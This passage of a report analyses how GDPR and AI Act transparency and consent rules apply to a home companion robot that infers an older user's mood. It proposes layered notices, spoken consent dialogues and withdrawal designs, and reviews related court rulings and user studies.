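The maker must name a lawful ground for each purpose, which Luka failed to do for Replika. A purpose such as "to improve your experience" is useless to Hanne because it could mean choosing a joke or messaging her daughter. A maker that relies on a legitimate interest must also state that interest. In *Mousse* (C-394/23, 2025), about a French railway company that asked online customers whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame", the Court of Justice held that a company cannot rely on an interest it did not disclose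 when it collected the data. A maker that gives a vague notice can therefore lose its lawful ground for training models.

The recipients are the daughter, the company that runs the language model and, after a fall, the emergency service. A notice may list categories of recipient instead of names. But if Hanne later asks who received her data, the maker normally has to name them (C-154/21, 2023), so it may as well name them in the notice.

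Hanne cannot tell from the robot whether her words are being sent outside the EU. If the language model runs there, the maker must disclose the transfer and the protection it relies on. This is either a European Commission decision that the country protects data adequately or a safeguard such as standard contractual clauses, and Hanne can get a copy of the safeguard.

The maker must also give a storage period, or the criteria for setting one. For a robot it must give several, because video, transcripts, mood labels and learned values, such as Hanne's 0.46 for jokes, may be kept for different lengths of time. "We delete recordings after 30 days" is true but misleading if the label "low mood" stays in the profile for years.

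The maker must also tell Hanne that she can see, correct, delete or transfer her data, restrict or object to its use, withdraw her consent, and complain to the data protection authority. It has to present the right to object separately from everything else. It must tell her whether she has to supply the data and what happens if she doesn't. This may be the most practical item for Hanne, because she learns that without the camera she loses fall detection but keeps the reminders.

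The duty to inform users continues after the first day. If a software update adds a new purpose for their data, such as a weekly mood report, the maker must tell them before the reports begin.

### When the software draws its own conclusions

The maker must give users the Article 13 information when it collects their data, and in December 2025 the Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that this applies even to data collected only by observing someone (C-422/24). The case concerned a Stockholm transport company whose ticket inspectors wore body cameras that recorded continuously. A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* reports that the cameras overwrote the footage after one minute unless the inspector pressed a button. The Swedish authority fined the company 16 million kronor, 4 million of it for informing passengers badly.

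The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly, so Article 14 and its later deadlines applied. The Court disagreed because people can be a direct source of data without knowing it or doing anything, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *GDPR* (2025). Article 13 therefore covers Hanne's flat tone and her walk to the kitchen at 3 a.m., and the maker must inform her by the time the sensors start. This would probably be true even if the maker deleted the recording quickly.

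The label "low mood" is different because the software produces it. According to the legal news service DataGuidance, the EU Court of Justice held in *Másdi* (C-169/23, 2024), a Hungarian case, that Article 14 of the GDPR covers data "generated by the controller itself". The Court repeated the point a few months later about a credit profile.

Article 14 adds the categories of data and their source to the notice. The maker must provide this information within a reasonable time, at most a month. The deadline is earlier if the maker uses the data to contact Hanne or passes them to someone else, so it must tell her about the mood labels no later than the first alert to her daughter. In practice it must tell her even earlier, because it needs her explicit consent for mood inference, and consent counts only if she knows what she is agreeing to.

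The one-month limit matters more for conclusions nobody planned. A language model that records whatever looks like a fact may record that Hanne worries about money, although the notice mentioned only health, mood and family. The maker must then tell her about this new category of data, if it is allowed to keep the data at all.

Article 14 does not require the maker to tell users about every entry in their profiles. Hanne can learn from the notice that the software draws conclusions about her social life, but she has to request her data to see the word "lonely", unless the robot displays her profile as HARMONI does.

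### A joke, an alert and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller that uses software to make such decisions must also include in its notice "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for that person.

Choosing a joke does not meet this test because, although the software chooses alone, hearing a joke instead of a waltz has very little effect on Hanne. The maker therefore does not have to explain Q, α and r to her. It should still tell her that the robot builds a profile of her and what the consequences are, under a GDPR recital that covers profiling in general.

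An alert that makes her daughter phone is probably minor too, and the daughter decides for herself what to do. Suppose, however, that Hanne joins a home-care service whose software counts her low evenings each month and adds or cancels visits accordingly. Losing a carer's visit is a significant effect for someone who lives alone. Article 22 may still apply if an employee uses the score to set the visits. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), about a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Article 22 would not apply if the employee went to see Hanne and made her own judgement, but it would if the employee always followed the score.

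In C-203/22 (2025), the Court explained what "logic" means. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked about the logic, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The case was about her right of access, but the Court reads that right together with the matching words in Articles 13 and 14.

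For Hanne, an explanation of this kind could be short:

> "We have added two visits a week because the robot marked 11 evenings in May as low. It based this mainly on your short answers and flat voice. If it had marked fewer than eight evenings as low, your visits would have stayed the same."

The service can give this explanation only if its system uses a threshold of eight evenings. If a language model reads Hanne's whole profile and proposes a number of visits, perhaps nobody will know which evenings counted, and the Court was clear that complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this, because the text it produces may not match how it reached the number. The duty to explain therefore favours simple rules wherever the robot's output affects someone's care.

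Companies also cannot refuse outright to give an explanation by claiming trade secrets. Under the same ruling, a controller that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the user's interest in an explanation.

*Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2022) recommends telling users what data a robot collects, why it collects them, how it stores them and how it uses them to adapt. The GDPR already covers most of this, but it does not require an explanation of how the robot uses data to make small choices, such as telling a joke.

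The recommendation comes from three studies in which people discussed what they wanted from a robot coach. In the first, eight students and three professional coaches talked about an imaginary robot in online interviews, and the students also met in groups. In the second, Axelsson and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had just done positive psychology exercises with Pepper, a humanoid robot. In the third, three of those people and two coaches discussed the sessions and edited the robot's lines.

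The studies had 11, 20 and 5 participants, but at most 33 different people. Privacy was among the drawbacks participants expected. None of the studies was designed for people like Hanne. They gathered opinions without testing whether informed users fare better, so they are decent evidence that people want such an explanation but don't show how well it works. Still, the maker needs only one sentence to give it: "I remember which jokes make you smile, and tell more of those."

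### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has added two duties, which also apply to robots sold before that date. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Whoever deploys an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. The fine for breaking either duty is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

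The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, list AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. Providers need not tell users that they are interacting with an AI if this is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly and does not let providers rely on it where the likely users include older people or people with cognitive disabilities to whom it is less obvious. Hanne's robot must therefore announce that it is an AI, even if its plastic body seems to make that obvious.

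A voice-based system should say at the start that it is a machine. A tone alone, a line in the terms of use, or the vague word "assistant" is not enough. One clear announcement per person is usually sufficient, but the Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary for older users and for companions to which people may become attached. It also warns that people stop noticing a message they hear too often. The robot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. For example, if a user asks whether it slept well, it should probably mention that it is a machine.

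The Commission notes that, under EU consumer law, the fact that a companion runs on AI may be a main characteristic that the seller must disclose before the sale. If the daughter buys the robot, she gets this information rather than Hanne, which is another reason for the robot to tell Hanne directly.

### Who announces emotion recognition in a private home

Like the workplace ban, the second duty covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as Hanne's face or voice. The joke rule is harder to classify. Under the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), observing that someone smiles is not emotion recognition, but inferring an emotion from the smile is. Hanne's robot counts a smile as a sign that she enjoyed the joke, so the rule probably qualifies as emotion recognition. The draft also includes a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's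 mood, even if nobody else sees the result.

The duty falls on the deployer. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so neither Hanne nor her daughter is one. A care home or home-care service that supplied the robot clearly would be. If Hanne buys the robot herself, only the maker could be the deployer.

There is a good case for treating the maker as a deployer as well as a provider. The Commission accepts that one company can be both, and links the deployer's role to responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. The maker decided that its servers would analyse Hanne's voice, which labels they would produce and when a label would trigger a message. If the maker is not a deployer, nobody has to tell people about emotion recognition in private homes, where they may be exposed to it for years.

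The first argument against this is that, in ordinary language, Hanne is the one using the robot. In the Commission's own example, someone makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card. The provider must still mark the image as AI-generated, but the deployer's duty to label deepfakes does not apply, and the Commission does not transfer it to the provider. If running the servers made a company the deployer, almost every online AI service would be the deployer whenever a customer used it.

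The first reading seems better for a robot like Hanne's, because the maker's servers infer her mood all evening without her asking, whereas the person with the Christmas card requests each image. No court has decided the point. Even if the first reading is wrong, the GDPR provides most of the same protection, since Articles 13 and 14 require the maker to tell Hanne about mood inference.

The gap remains for a robot that does all its analysis on the device and sends the maker nothing. The maker then probably controls no personal data, the household exemption covers Hanne, and nobody clearly owes a visitor any notice of emotion recognition. It is awkward that the most private design carries the weakest duty to inform, but a maker can still build in the announcement.

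### A notice for Hanne in three layers

The Court allows layered notices, with the most important information first and the rest somewhere easy to reach. For Hanne's robot, the first layer is a single spoken sentence that serves both the AI Act and the GDPR:

> "I'm an AI robot, not a person, and I record what you say and guess your mood from your face and voice."

The robot plays this message on the first day before it stores anything, and again at the first conversation of each day because Hanne has memory loss. It also plays the message when someone new arrives or when Hanne seems unsure what she is talking to. During a long evening, "Remember, I'm an AI robot" is enough, and she is less likely to stop noticing it.

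The second layer takes about a minute to say. In this version the maker is called Example Robotics, and the storage periods are invented.

> "Example Robotics makes me and keeps what I record. I use a camera and a microphone to talk with you, to remind you of things and to notice if you fall. The company keeps a written copy of our conversations for 30 days, and a list of facts about you until you delete it. A company in the United States helps write my answers. My software also guesses how you feel. When it guesses that you are low, it sends your daughter a message, and about half of those messages are wrong. I keep track of which jokes and songs make you smile, so I can choose better ones. You can say no to the mood guesses or the camera and still keep your reminders. You can ask me 'What do you know about me?' whenever you like. The blue booklet has the details."

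The wording "Example Robotics keeps" is deliberate, because if the robot only spoke of what "I remember", Hanne could think the memory was private between the two of them. The error rate comes from the earlier alert table. The GDPR does not expressly require disclosing it, but without it Hanne cannot judge what she is letting her daughter receive.

She hears this explanation during set-up, before she agrees to anything and while the camera is still off. The maker should repeat it whenever the robot's functions or the recipients of her data change, and whenever she asks. No rule sets how often to repeat it if nothing changes, but every three months would be reasonable for someone who forgets appointments, perhaps when her daughter is there. Two separate questions are whether hearing it changes what she does and what the maker should do if she can no longer follow it.

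The third layer is the full document, in large print in the box and also online.

| Item | Entry in Hanne's booklet |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Example Robotics: address, telephone number, data protection officer's email |
| What the company holds | Recordings, written conversations, facts and mood labels, and a score for each kind of joke or song. Your daughter supplied "mild memory loss"; our software produces the labels and scores |
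| Why, and on what ground | Conversation, bin-day reminders and choosing jokes: your contract. Tablet reminders, mood labels and alerts: your explicit consent. Fall detection: your contract and your explicit consent. Emergency call if you are unconscious: protecting your life. Training our software: only if you agree separately |
| Who receives data | Your daughter (alerts only), the company that writes the replies (by name), the ambulance service after a fall |
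| Transfers abroad | United States, under standard contract clauses; ask us for a copy |
| How long we keep it | Video: one minute, unless you fall. Sound: one day. Written conversations: 30 days. Mood labels: 90 days. Facts and scores: until you delete them or return the robot |
| Your rights | See, correct, delete or take away your data; restrict its use; withdraw consent at any time; complain to the data protection authority (address) |
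| What you can refuse | Without the camera: no fall detection. Without mood labels: no alerts. Conversation and reminders continue |
| Automatic steps | The software sends an alert each evening it marks as low. Nobody checks the alert first |

The table omits the right to object because none of these uses relies on the maker's legitimate interests. If one did, the maker would have to present that right prominently and separately. The table gives the contract as the legal basis for choosing jokes, although a more cautious maker would ask for consent, since the choice depends on reading her smiles.

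Hanne gets the booklet with the robot, and a new edition whenever an entry changes. Few people read such documents, and she may not either, but the booklet is still useful to her daughter, a lawyer, and a regulator checking the spoken versions against it.

### What bystanders can be told

Hanne's neighbour has never seen the booklet. If she talks to the robot, the AI Act entitles her to the announcement too, because the Commission counts each new person's first interaction separately. Under the body-camera ruling, she is also a direct source of data, so the GDPR requires the maker to give her the information at once. Article 13's only exception is for people who already have the information, so the maker is not excused if informing her would take too much effort.

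Hanne has no data protection duties towards the neighbour because of the household exemption. The maker may ask her to warn her visitors, but it still has its own duty to inform them, and she may forget. The robot must therefore tell visitors itself, by playing its sentence when a second face appears. This only requires counting faces, so it avoids the biometric matching that caused trouble in the hotel example.

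A small card on the robot could carry the rest: who controls the data, the purposes and legal ground for processing, the recipients, how long the data are stored, and the right to ask for access and deletion. The CJEU lists these items in its press release. A light that shows when the microphone is on would also help. Even a clear card would not supply the missing Article 9 exception if the neighbour mentions her chemotherapy.

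People Hanne only talks about are harder to inform. When she tells the robot about her sister's divorce, the maker gets data about the sister from someone else, so Article 14 applies. Its exception for cases where informing someone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort fits a maker with no address for the sister. The maker must then protect the sister in other ways, for instance by publishing the notice online. It would be better not to store information about the divorce at all.

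A hospital can obtain consent before people meet the robot. In *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*, Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues (2024) tested a humanoid robot called ARI at a day hospital in Paris, where people with suspected dementia spend long days waiting between appointments, usually with a relative or friend. The tests were part of the EU-funded SPRING project, which involved more than 60 patients and companions and admitted only people who had signed a consent form.

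ARI's hardware shows why. The robot is 1.65 metres tall and has four microphones and two 180-degree cameras, one on its chest and one on its back, so few places in a room are out of its view. Its software can also convert a voice into a signature of 192 numbers and store it to recognise the speaker later, which singles a person out even without a name. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues did all the computing on the premises and, for ethical reasons, tested some parts of the system only in their laboratories.

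Users cannot realistically ask visitors to their home to sign a consent form. The closest equivalent is a visitor mode, in which the robot announces itself when it detects a second face, stops recording, and resumes only when the user turns recording back on.

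## How a robot can ask for consent and let people withdraw it

Hanne, unlike her visitors, lives with the robot, so the maker can ask for her consent properly and ask again later. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, the controller must also be able to prove that the person consented and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. The EDPB explains these conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). If any condition is not met, the consent is invalid, and the maker has no lawful ground for the data processing that relied on it.

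| Condition | A set-up that meets it | A set-up that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Hanne refuses mood tracking and keeps her tablet reminders | The robot gives tablet reminders only to people who accept mood tracking |
| Specific | One question each for memory, mood and alerts | One "accept" for all uses |
| Informed | The robot says which company wants the data, what data and why, and that Hanne can stop later | "I'd like to get to know you better. Is that all right?" |
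| Unambiguous | "Yes, I agree", in answer to a question | The robot counts silence or a nod as a yes |
| Provable | The maker stores the question, the answer and the date | The maker can show only that its software always asks |
| As easy to withdraw as to give | Hanne tells the robot to stop | Hanne says yes to the robot but has to ring an office on weekdays to say no |

### The conditions in practice

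The maker may sometimes make consent a condition of a service. In one of the EDPB's examples, an airline asks disabled passengers for explicit consent to use health information, because it cannot arrange their assistance without it. Similarly, the maker can require consent for medication reminders, because the robot cannot give them without storing which medicines Hanne takes, and for conversation, because the company's servers cannot produce a reply to a remark about her knees without processing it. But the robot can give reminders without tracking her mood, so the maker cannot require her to accept mood tracking to get them. It also cannot justify that requirement by pointing to a competitor's robot that gives reminders without tracking moods, because the EDPB counts only an equivalent service from the same company.

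The EDPB also looks at what people lose when they withdraw consent. In one example, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and works only partly once the user withdraws. This means her consent was never valid, and the company must delete the data it collected. In another example, a shopper who withdraws consent to personalised discounts goes back to getting general ones, which is acceptable. If Hanne stops the robot learning from her smiles, it may therefore choose jokes at random, but it must keep telling them.

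Withdrawal is harder to handle for memory, because a robot that forgets every conversation is worse company, and the EDPB says that withdrawal must not lower the level of service. But the robot cannot recall Hanne's sister's name without storing it. The sensible reading of the EDPB's rule is that Hanne may lose only the functions that depend on the data she has withdrawn consent for.

A care home has to be more careful than a shop about relying on consent. The European Data Protection Board considers most employees' consent to monitoring invalid because they may fear the consequences of refusing. A resident who depends on the staff for meals and washing is probably in a similar position.

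Consent to use data for one purpose does not cover using the same data for another. In *Let's make up a story* (Hsu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a robot with a human operator made up stories with 16 older adults at a memory-care facility, who talked about their families, careers and religious beliefs. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a future robot could use such material to recommend activities, routines and social contacts. Someone who agreed to make up a story has not agreed to this further use, so a European robot maker relying on consent would have to ask again.

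Valid consent requires less information than the full notice contains. The EDPB lists the controller's identity, the purpose of each use, the type of data and the right to withdraw. Where relevant, it adds significant decisions that software makes alone and the risks of sending data abroad without safeguards. The list is short enough for a robot to say aloud. The EDPB also suggests testing the wording on a panel of customers until they understand it. For Hanne's robot, that panel should include people with memory loss.

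To consent, Hanne must do something that clearly means yes. The EDPB accepts gestures, such as waving at a smart camera, if the person knows what the gesture means. Gestures are risky with a sociable robot, though, because people also nod and murmur to show that they are listening. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), a remark that wakes an assistant by accident is very unlikely to count as consent.

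Hanne's consent must also be explicit for mood labels, alerts and anything else that concerns her health, which means she has to state it. The EDPB accepts "I consent" but not "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", which expresses only knowledge. A spoken statement can be enough. For consent by telephone, the EDPB expects the organisation to ask for a specific confirmation, such as a spoken yes or the press of a button. It also suggests a two-stage check, in which someone replies "I agree" and then confirms through a link or a code. A robot can similarly repeat what Hanne has agreed to and ask whether that is right.

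To prove all this, the maker needs a copy of what the robot told Hanne, her answer and the time. The EDPB notes in its voice assistant guidelines that a recording of the user's voice can serve as proof. But the duty to prove consent does not justify collecting more data than the proof requires, so a clip of the question and answer is enough.

### Ways of asking

A form at set-up gives the maker good proof of consent and plenty of room for detail. Hanne signs it before the robot records anything, as the law requires, but also before she knows what living with the robot is like. If her daughter signs instead, the maker does not have Hanne's consent.

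An app can show each use as a separate switch. The EDPB wants such settings to start at the minimum and to present all options equally. But the app will probably be on Hanne's daughter's phone, so Hanne would have to ask her for every change.

Spoken consent needs no screen, and Hanne already talks to the robot. Amazon introduced spoken consent in 2021 for its voice assistant Alexa, which also runs other companies' voice apps, called skills. In Amazon's sample dialogue, a user tells a taxi skill where she wants to go. Alexa then asks whether the skill may have her name, location and mobile number, and she can answer "I approve" or "no".

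Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, analysed this design and found four problems with it:

- Alexa prompts again after eight seconds, which puts people under time pressure. Refusing will probably end a request in which they have already invested some effort.
- The dialogue takes about 20 seconds, yet it leaves out who developed the skill, and only the skill explains what the data are for.
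- People who agree by voice cannot withdraw by voice.
- Alexa and the skill sound the same, so a dishonest skill could imitate Alexa's consent question.

Seymour and colleagues did not test the dialogue on users, but its problems are clear from the design. Hanne's robot can avoid most of them. It can give her as long as she likes to answer, and it can ask on a quiet morning instead of halfway through something she wants.

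Asking at the moment of use makes the question concrete. The EDPB recommends this for voice recognition. The assistant would ask "do you wish to be identified" and compare voices only after the person agrees, so it would not do this to everyone else in the room. Asking this way would be a bad introduction to the alerts, because the robot would first ask on an evening when its software classifies Hanne's mood as low. Seymour and colleagues also cite smartphone research in which people granted more permissions when apps asked in context, especially if the apps gave little or no reason. The maker should ask about alerts in advance. If Hanne agrees, the robot can still check with her before it sends each one.

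Dynamic consent lets people revisit their choices over time. Seymour and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users in the weeks and months after they first agree, and treat consent as a "living, ongoing practice". This matters for robots because people may keep them for years. Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016), in *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, imagine a seven-year-old who uses a learning robot for three years. By the time he is 30, a larger company has bought the manufacturer and merged the records of his speech and reading problems with its other data about him. They also imagine a woman with early Alzheimer's disease who uses a robot in a medical study and then buys it for her home. Her doctor no longer supervises its use, and her consent to the study would not cover the manufacturer's own purposes.

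### What experts and regulators advise

Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, asked eight experts from universities, industry and public policy what spoken consent should include. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and may revise their own. The researchers drew up 41 statements from the GDPR, earlier studies and research ethics guidance. The experts rated each one for how relevant it was, how easily a company could act on it and how usable the result would be. In a second round, they discussed the statements that had divided them most, and the researchers then asked them individual questions.

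Seven statements scored highly on all three measures. An assistant should require a clear yes, tell people how to withdraw, and say whether anyone will use the data to track them. It should have voice commands for withdrawing and should make the consent question clearly distinct, for example by asking it in a different voice. The company behind it should require every skill that uses spoken consent to publish a privacy policy, and should regularly check that the links to these policies still work.

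A different voice for consent requests makes sense on a platform with thousands of outside developers, where people need to know who is asking. Hanne's robot has one maker, and a second voice might make her think someone else is in the room. Seymour and colleagues themselves warned that people may hear each voice as a separate assistant. A fixed opening, such as "I have a question about your data", would separate the request from ordinary chat without that risk.

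The experts disagreed on how much the robot should say aloud. They all considered the purpose relevant, but some doubted that users benefit from hearing it every time. One thought it was usually enough to point to the privacy policy unless the data were special category data, which Hanne's mood labels are. The EDPB warns that a controller that leaves its identity or purpose to a later layer of information will find it difficult to prove informed consent, so the robot should say aloud who the controller is and why it is collecting the data.

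Seymour and colleagues recommend asking for consent only when consent is the legal ground. If a company would collect the data anyway under a contract, asking for consent implies a choice that people don't have. The robot should therefore tell Hanne that it stores her bin day, but ask for her consent to store data about her mood. The experts also liked general rules that people set once, but blanket consent to unknown companies and purposes is too vague for the GDPR. A general refusal is easier to defend, so Hanne could tell the robot once that nobody outside her family may ever hear about her health.

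The panel was small, with eight people, none of them a practising lawyer. The researchers acknowledge that experts with a compliance background tended to oppose statements that went beyond what the law required. The panel's advice is useful on what companies can build and what the law expects, but nobody in the study tried out a spoken consent dialogue.

The EDPB's advice on voice assistants means that Hanne's mood software should be off until she asks for it. As an example of data minimisation, the EDPB says that controllers should not analyse a user's voice to learn about their mental state or possible illnesses. That advice concerns assistants that mainly carry out commands, which don't require this information. Mood alerts do require some inference, so a user who asks for them gives the maker a purpose for it. The maker may still struggle to justify analysing Hanne's tone of voice, because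 voice and face added so little to words in Fournier and colleagues' tests.

### Three questions on a quiet morning

Suppose Hanne has heard the one-minute explanation and has agreed to conversation, reminders and fall detection. A few days later, when she is alone and in no hurry, the robot begins:

> "I have three questions about your data. You can say no to any of them, and I'll still talk with you and remind you of things. Example Robotics would like to keep what you tell me, including things about your health, so that I can mention it another day. Do you agree?"

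The contract covers the conversation, but a record of what Hanne says will include health details, such as how her knees feel and how she sleeps, so the maker also needs her explicit consent, and her booklet should list it. Hanne asks what sort of things the robot would store. It gives two examples, that her knees hurt and that her sister is coming on Sunday, and tells her she can hear the list or remove something whenever she likes. She says, "Yes, you can keep that." The robot repeats what she has agreed to, asks whether that is right and waits for a second yes before it stores anything.

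> "Example Robotics would also like to guess how you feel from your words, your face and your voice, so that I can choose what to say. It would keep the guesses for 90 days. About half the evenings it marks as low in mood are ordinary ones. Do you agree?"

Hanne laughs and says, "Well, you can try." This is probably a yes, but the robot should not rely on a probable yes for health data, so it asks her to say either "I agree" or "no." She says, "I agree." If she had said nothing, the guesses would have stayed off.

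> "My last question is about your daughter. May Example Robotics send her a message when the guess is that you are feeling low? About half of those messages would be wrong."

Hanne says, "No, she'd only worry." The robot answers, "Then I won't message her about your mood. You can tell me if you change your mind." It records the refusal and does not ask for a reason or ask again more gently.

The robot has good reason to ask about alerts when the daughter is out of the room, since Hanne might find it hard to refuse in front of her. Hanne has now agreed to let the robot use its mood guesses to choose conversation, but not to send messages. A single question about "mood features" would have forced her to accept the messages or lose the better-chosen conversation.

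### When Hanne changes her mind

Three weeks later, Hanne says, "I don't like you watching my face." The robot has to recognise this as a possible withdrawal, because requiring a fixed command would give her one more thing to remember. It pauses the mood software, then asks one question: "Shall I stop guessing your mood for good?" She says yes.

The robot and the company's servers then stop the analysis, including the smile detection used for the jokes, since nobody who says this would expect the robot to keep scoring her smiles. The camera keeps running for fall detection, which she agreed to separately. Because she complained about being watched, the robot should tell her that it is still on. If she objects to that too, the robot switches the camera off and explains that it can no longer detect a fall.

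The robot then confirms what it has done. The EDPB wants people to be able to exercise their rights through easy voice commands and to receive confirmation, either spoken or in writing. Hanne may forget a spoken confirmation, so a printed note or a letter would help if she wants one. The EDPB also says that people who consented through a device's own interface must be able to withdraw consent there, so a robot that accepted Hanne's spoken consent cannot send her to a website to withdraw it.

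What the company did before the person withdrew consent remains lawful. It must delete the stored guesses unless it has another lawful reason to keep them, and it cannot quietly switch to legitimate interests because consent was withdrawn. How much it must delete, for example from backups and trained models, is a separate problem.

| Function | After she refuses the alerts | After she stops the mood guesses | If she also stops the memory |
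|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Recalls earlier talks and adjusts to her mood | Recalls earlier talks | Starts afresh each time |
| Jokes and music | Chosen from her scores | Chosen at random or at her request | The same |
| Messages to her daughter about mood | None | None | None |
| Reminders | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Fall detection | Continues | Continues | Continues |

If she turns off the robot's memory, it can still follow a conversation while it lasts, and it keeps the times of her appointments and tablets. The robot should explain the change in these practical terms. The EDPB says that companies should explain clearly and measurably how deletion affects a service, and should not nudge people to keep their data. The robot can accurately say "I won't remember your sister's visit next week", but saying "I won't know you any more" would pressure her to keep the memory on.

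The maker keeps a short record of the wording of each question, the user's answers, and the date she withdrew consent. The maker can keep this record only as long as legal obligations or claims require. The record should be separate from the profile that the language model reads. Otherwise, the model might start conversations about why she withdrew.

Voice assistants often cannot tell who is speaking, and recognising Hanne's voice would require another explicit consent. A simple solution is to let anyone in the room pause the mood guesses or the memory, but let only Hanne turn them back on, after the robot asks for her consent again. Pausing fall detection is riskier, so the robot should ask her before it obeys a visitor.

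### How often to ask

The experts in the 2023 study by Seymour and colleagues rejected regular renewal of consent as neither very relevant nor usable, and one of them predicted fatigue, habituation and lack of attention. The EDPB accepts that people stop reading consent requests that come too often, and that asking once can be enough in principle. It still recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals as good practice.

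The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the experts were thinking of skills that request an address or a telephone number, whereas Hanne's robot could record her moods for years after a single yes that she no longer remembers. A check-in can also inform her without requiring an answer. For example, the robot could say "I'm still guessing your mood. Tell me if you want me to stop" as part of the explanation it repeats every three months.

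The robot needs to ask Hanne again before her data is used for a new purpose or another company relies on her consent. It also seems worthwhile to review her consent properly once after the first month, because by then she knows what the robot does with her answers.

A robot should treat a refusal as lasting longer than a yes, because asking again after a yes lets Hanne withdraw, while asking again after a refusal gives the maker another chance to get her consent. The governments' draft of the Digital Omnibus sets a minimum wait of four months before asking again after a refusal. In the Commission's proposal, a one-click consent would be valid for six months, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Makers can apply these limits before either becomes law. If Hanne has refused the alerts, the robot should not bring them up again until she does or the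 alerts change.

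## Whether people can understand and refuse a sociable robot

Hanne's answers to the robot's three questions would satisfy a lawyer, but she gave them to a companion she likes, about software she cannot see. Her answers protect her only if she understood what she was agreeing to and could have said no. Researchers have studied both conditions, mostly with people younger than she is.

### What people think a robot records

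Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 Americans about a home robot that could recognise faces and voices, move around, connect to the internet and adapt to its owner. To make participants treat it as a real product, the researchers claimed to be helping a company collect opinions on it, and revealed the deception afterwards. All 19 owned a smart home device and had used a chatbot, so they were probably better prepared than many buyers.

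About half the participants had never heard the term "social robot". Most pictured something like Alexa or ChatGPT, and about half worried about the cameras and microphones. A few disliked the idea that a robot could infer things about them. One woman had looked up the data Google held about her and found information she had never provided. Another had no concerns because she "wouldn't even know where to begin". Nobody mentioned that a language model can memorise personal details from its training data and later reveal them to other people.

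Participants wrongly expected the American health privacy law, HIPAA, to cover a robot with a medical purpose. A good notice can correct a mistake like that, but it does less for people who have given up on privacy. One participant called what the big technology companies know "so terrifying" but accepted it as part of the "social contract" with them. Someone who agrees because refusing seems pointless may not have made much of a choice, even if they are well informed.

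We can learn little from the interviews about what Hanne believes. The participants were 46 on average, mostly well educated, and discussing a robot they had never encountered. When they talked about older users, they often imagined their own parents. Most were comfortable with the idea of buying the robot for an older relative, which matters because the buyer is often someone like Hanne's daughter.

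### Being told and being asked

In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) studied what makes a robot's use of personal data seem acceptable. They showed 200 people, aged 21 to 76, four videos of about two minutes each. In every video, a client wearing an activity tracker meets a human coach and the coach's robot assistant, an animated figure on a screen. The camera looks over the client's shoulder, and the researchers asked viewers to imagine being the client.

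In a scenario shown to viewers, a robot tells a coach that a client exercised on Friday morning. It adds that a calendar entry for a date night, together with other data, might indicate "an intimate activity". Nilgar and colleagues chose this embarrassing detail so that viewers would feel the risk to privacy.

The robots in the videos, each with its own name, differed in three features. For transparency, the robot either named only the types of data it had collected or also told the client beforehand what it had concluded from them. For user control, it either asked the client's permission to use the information in the session or didn't ask. For proactivity, it either volunteered information during the session or waited until the coach asked. After each video, viewers rated from 1 to 7 how appropriately the robot had treated the client's privacy and how much they trusted the robot.

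| Robot | Explains its conclusions | Asks permission | Speaks unprompted | Privacy appropriateness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminaid | No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Cherami | Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| Serenova | No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Riley | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking permission made by far the largest difference, raising the privacy rating by 1.6 points and trust by 0.6 on average. But the highest privacy rating was still less than a point above the middle of the scale.

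The study design used by Nilgar and colleagues cannot separate the effects of transparency and proactivity. The robots varied in three features, each with two settings, and the study filmed four of the eight possible combinations, chosen so that any two videos differ in exactly two features. Riley scored 0.58 higher than Serenova on privacy, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Riley explained its conclusions and spoke unprompted, while Serenova did neither, so viewers may have liked the explanation, the initiative or both together.

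The same problem affects permission, because no two videos differ in that alone. But to explain the result without permission, viewers would have to like robots that both explain and volunteer, or do neither, and dislike robots that do only one, which is hard to believe. Some evidence also suggests that explanation achieves little by itself. Nilgar and colleagues expected people to prefer a robot that explains and a robot that waits, but Cherami, which did both, scored only 0.17 higher than Luminaid, which did neither.

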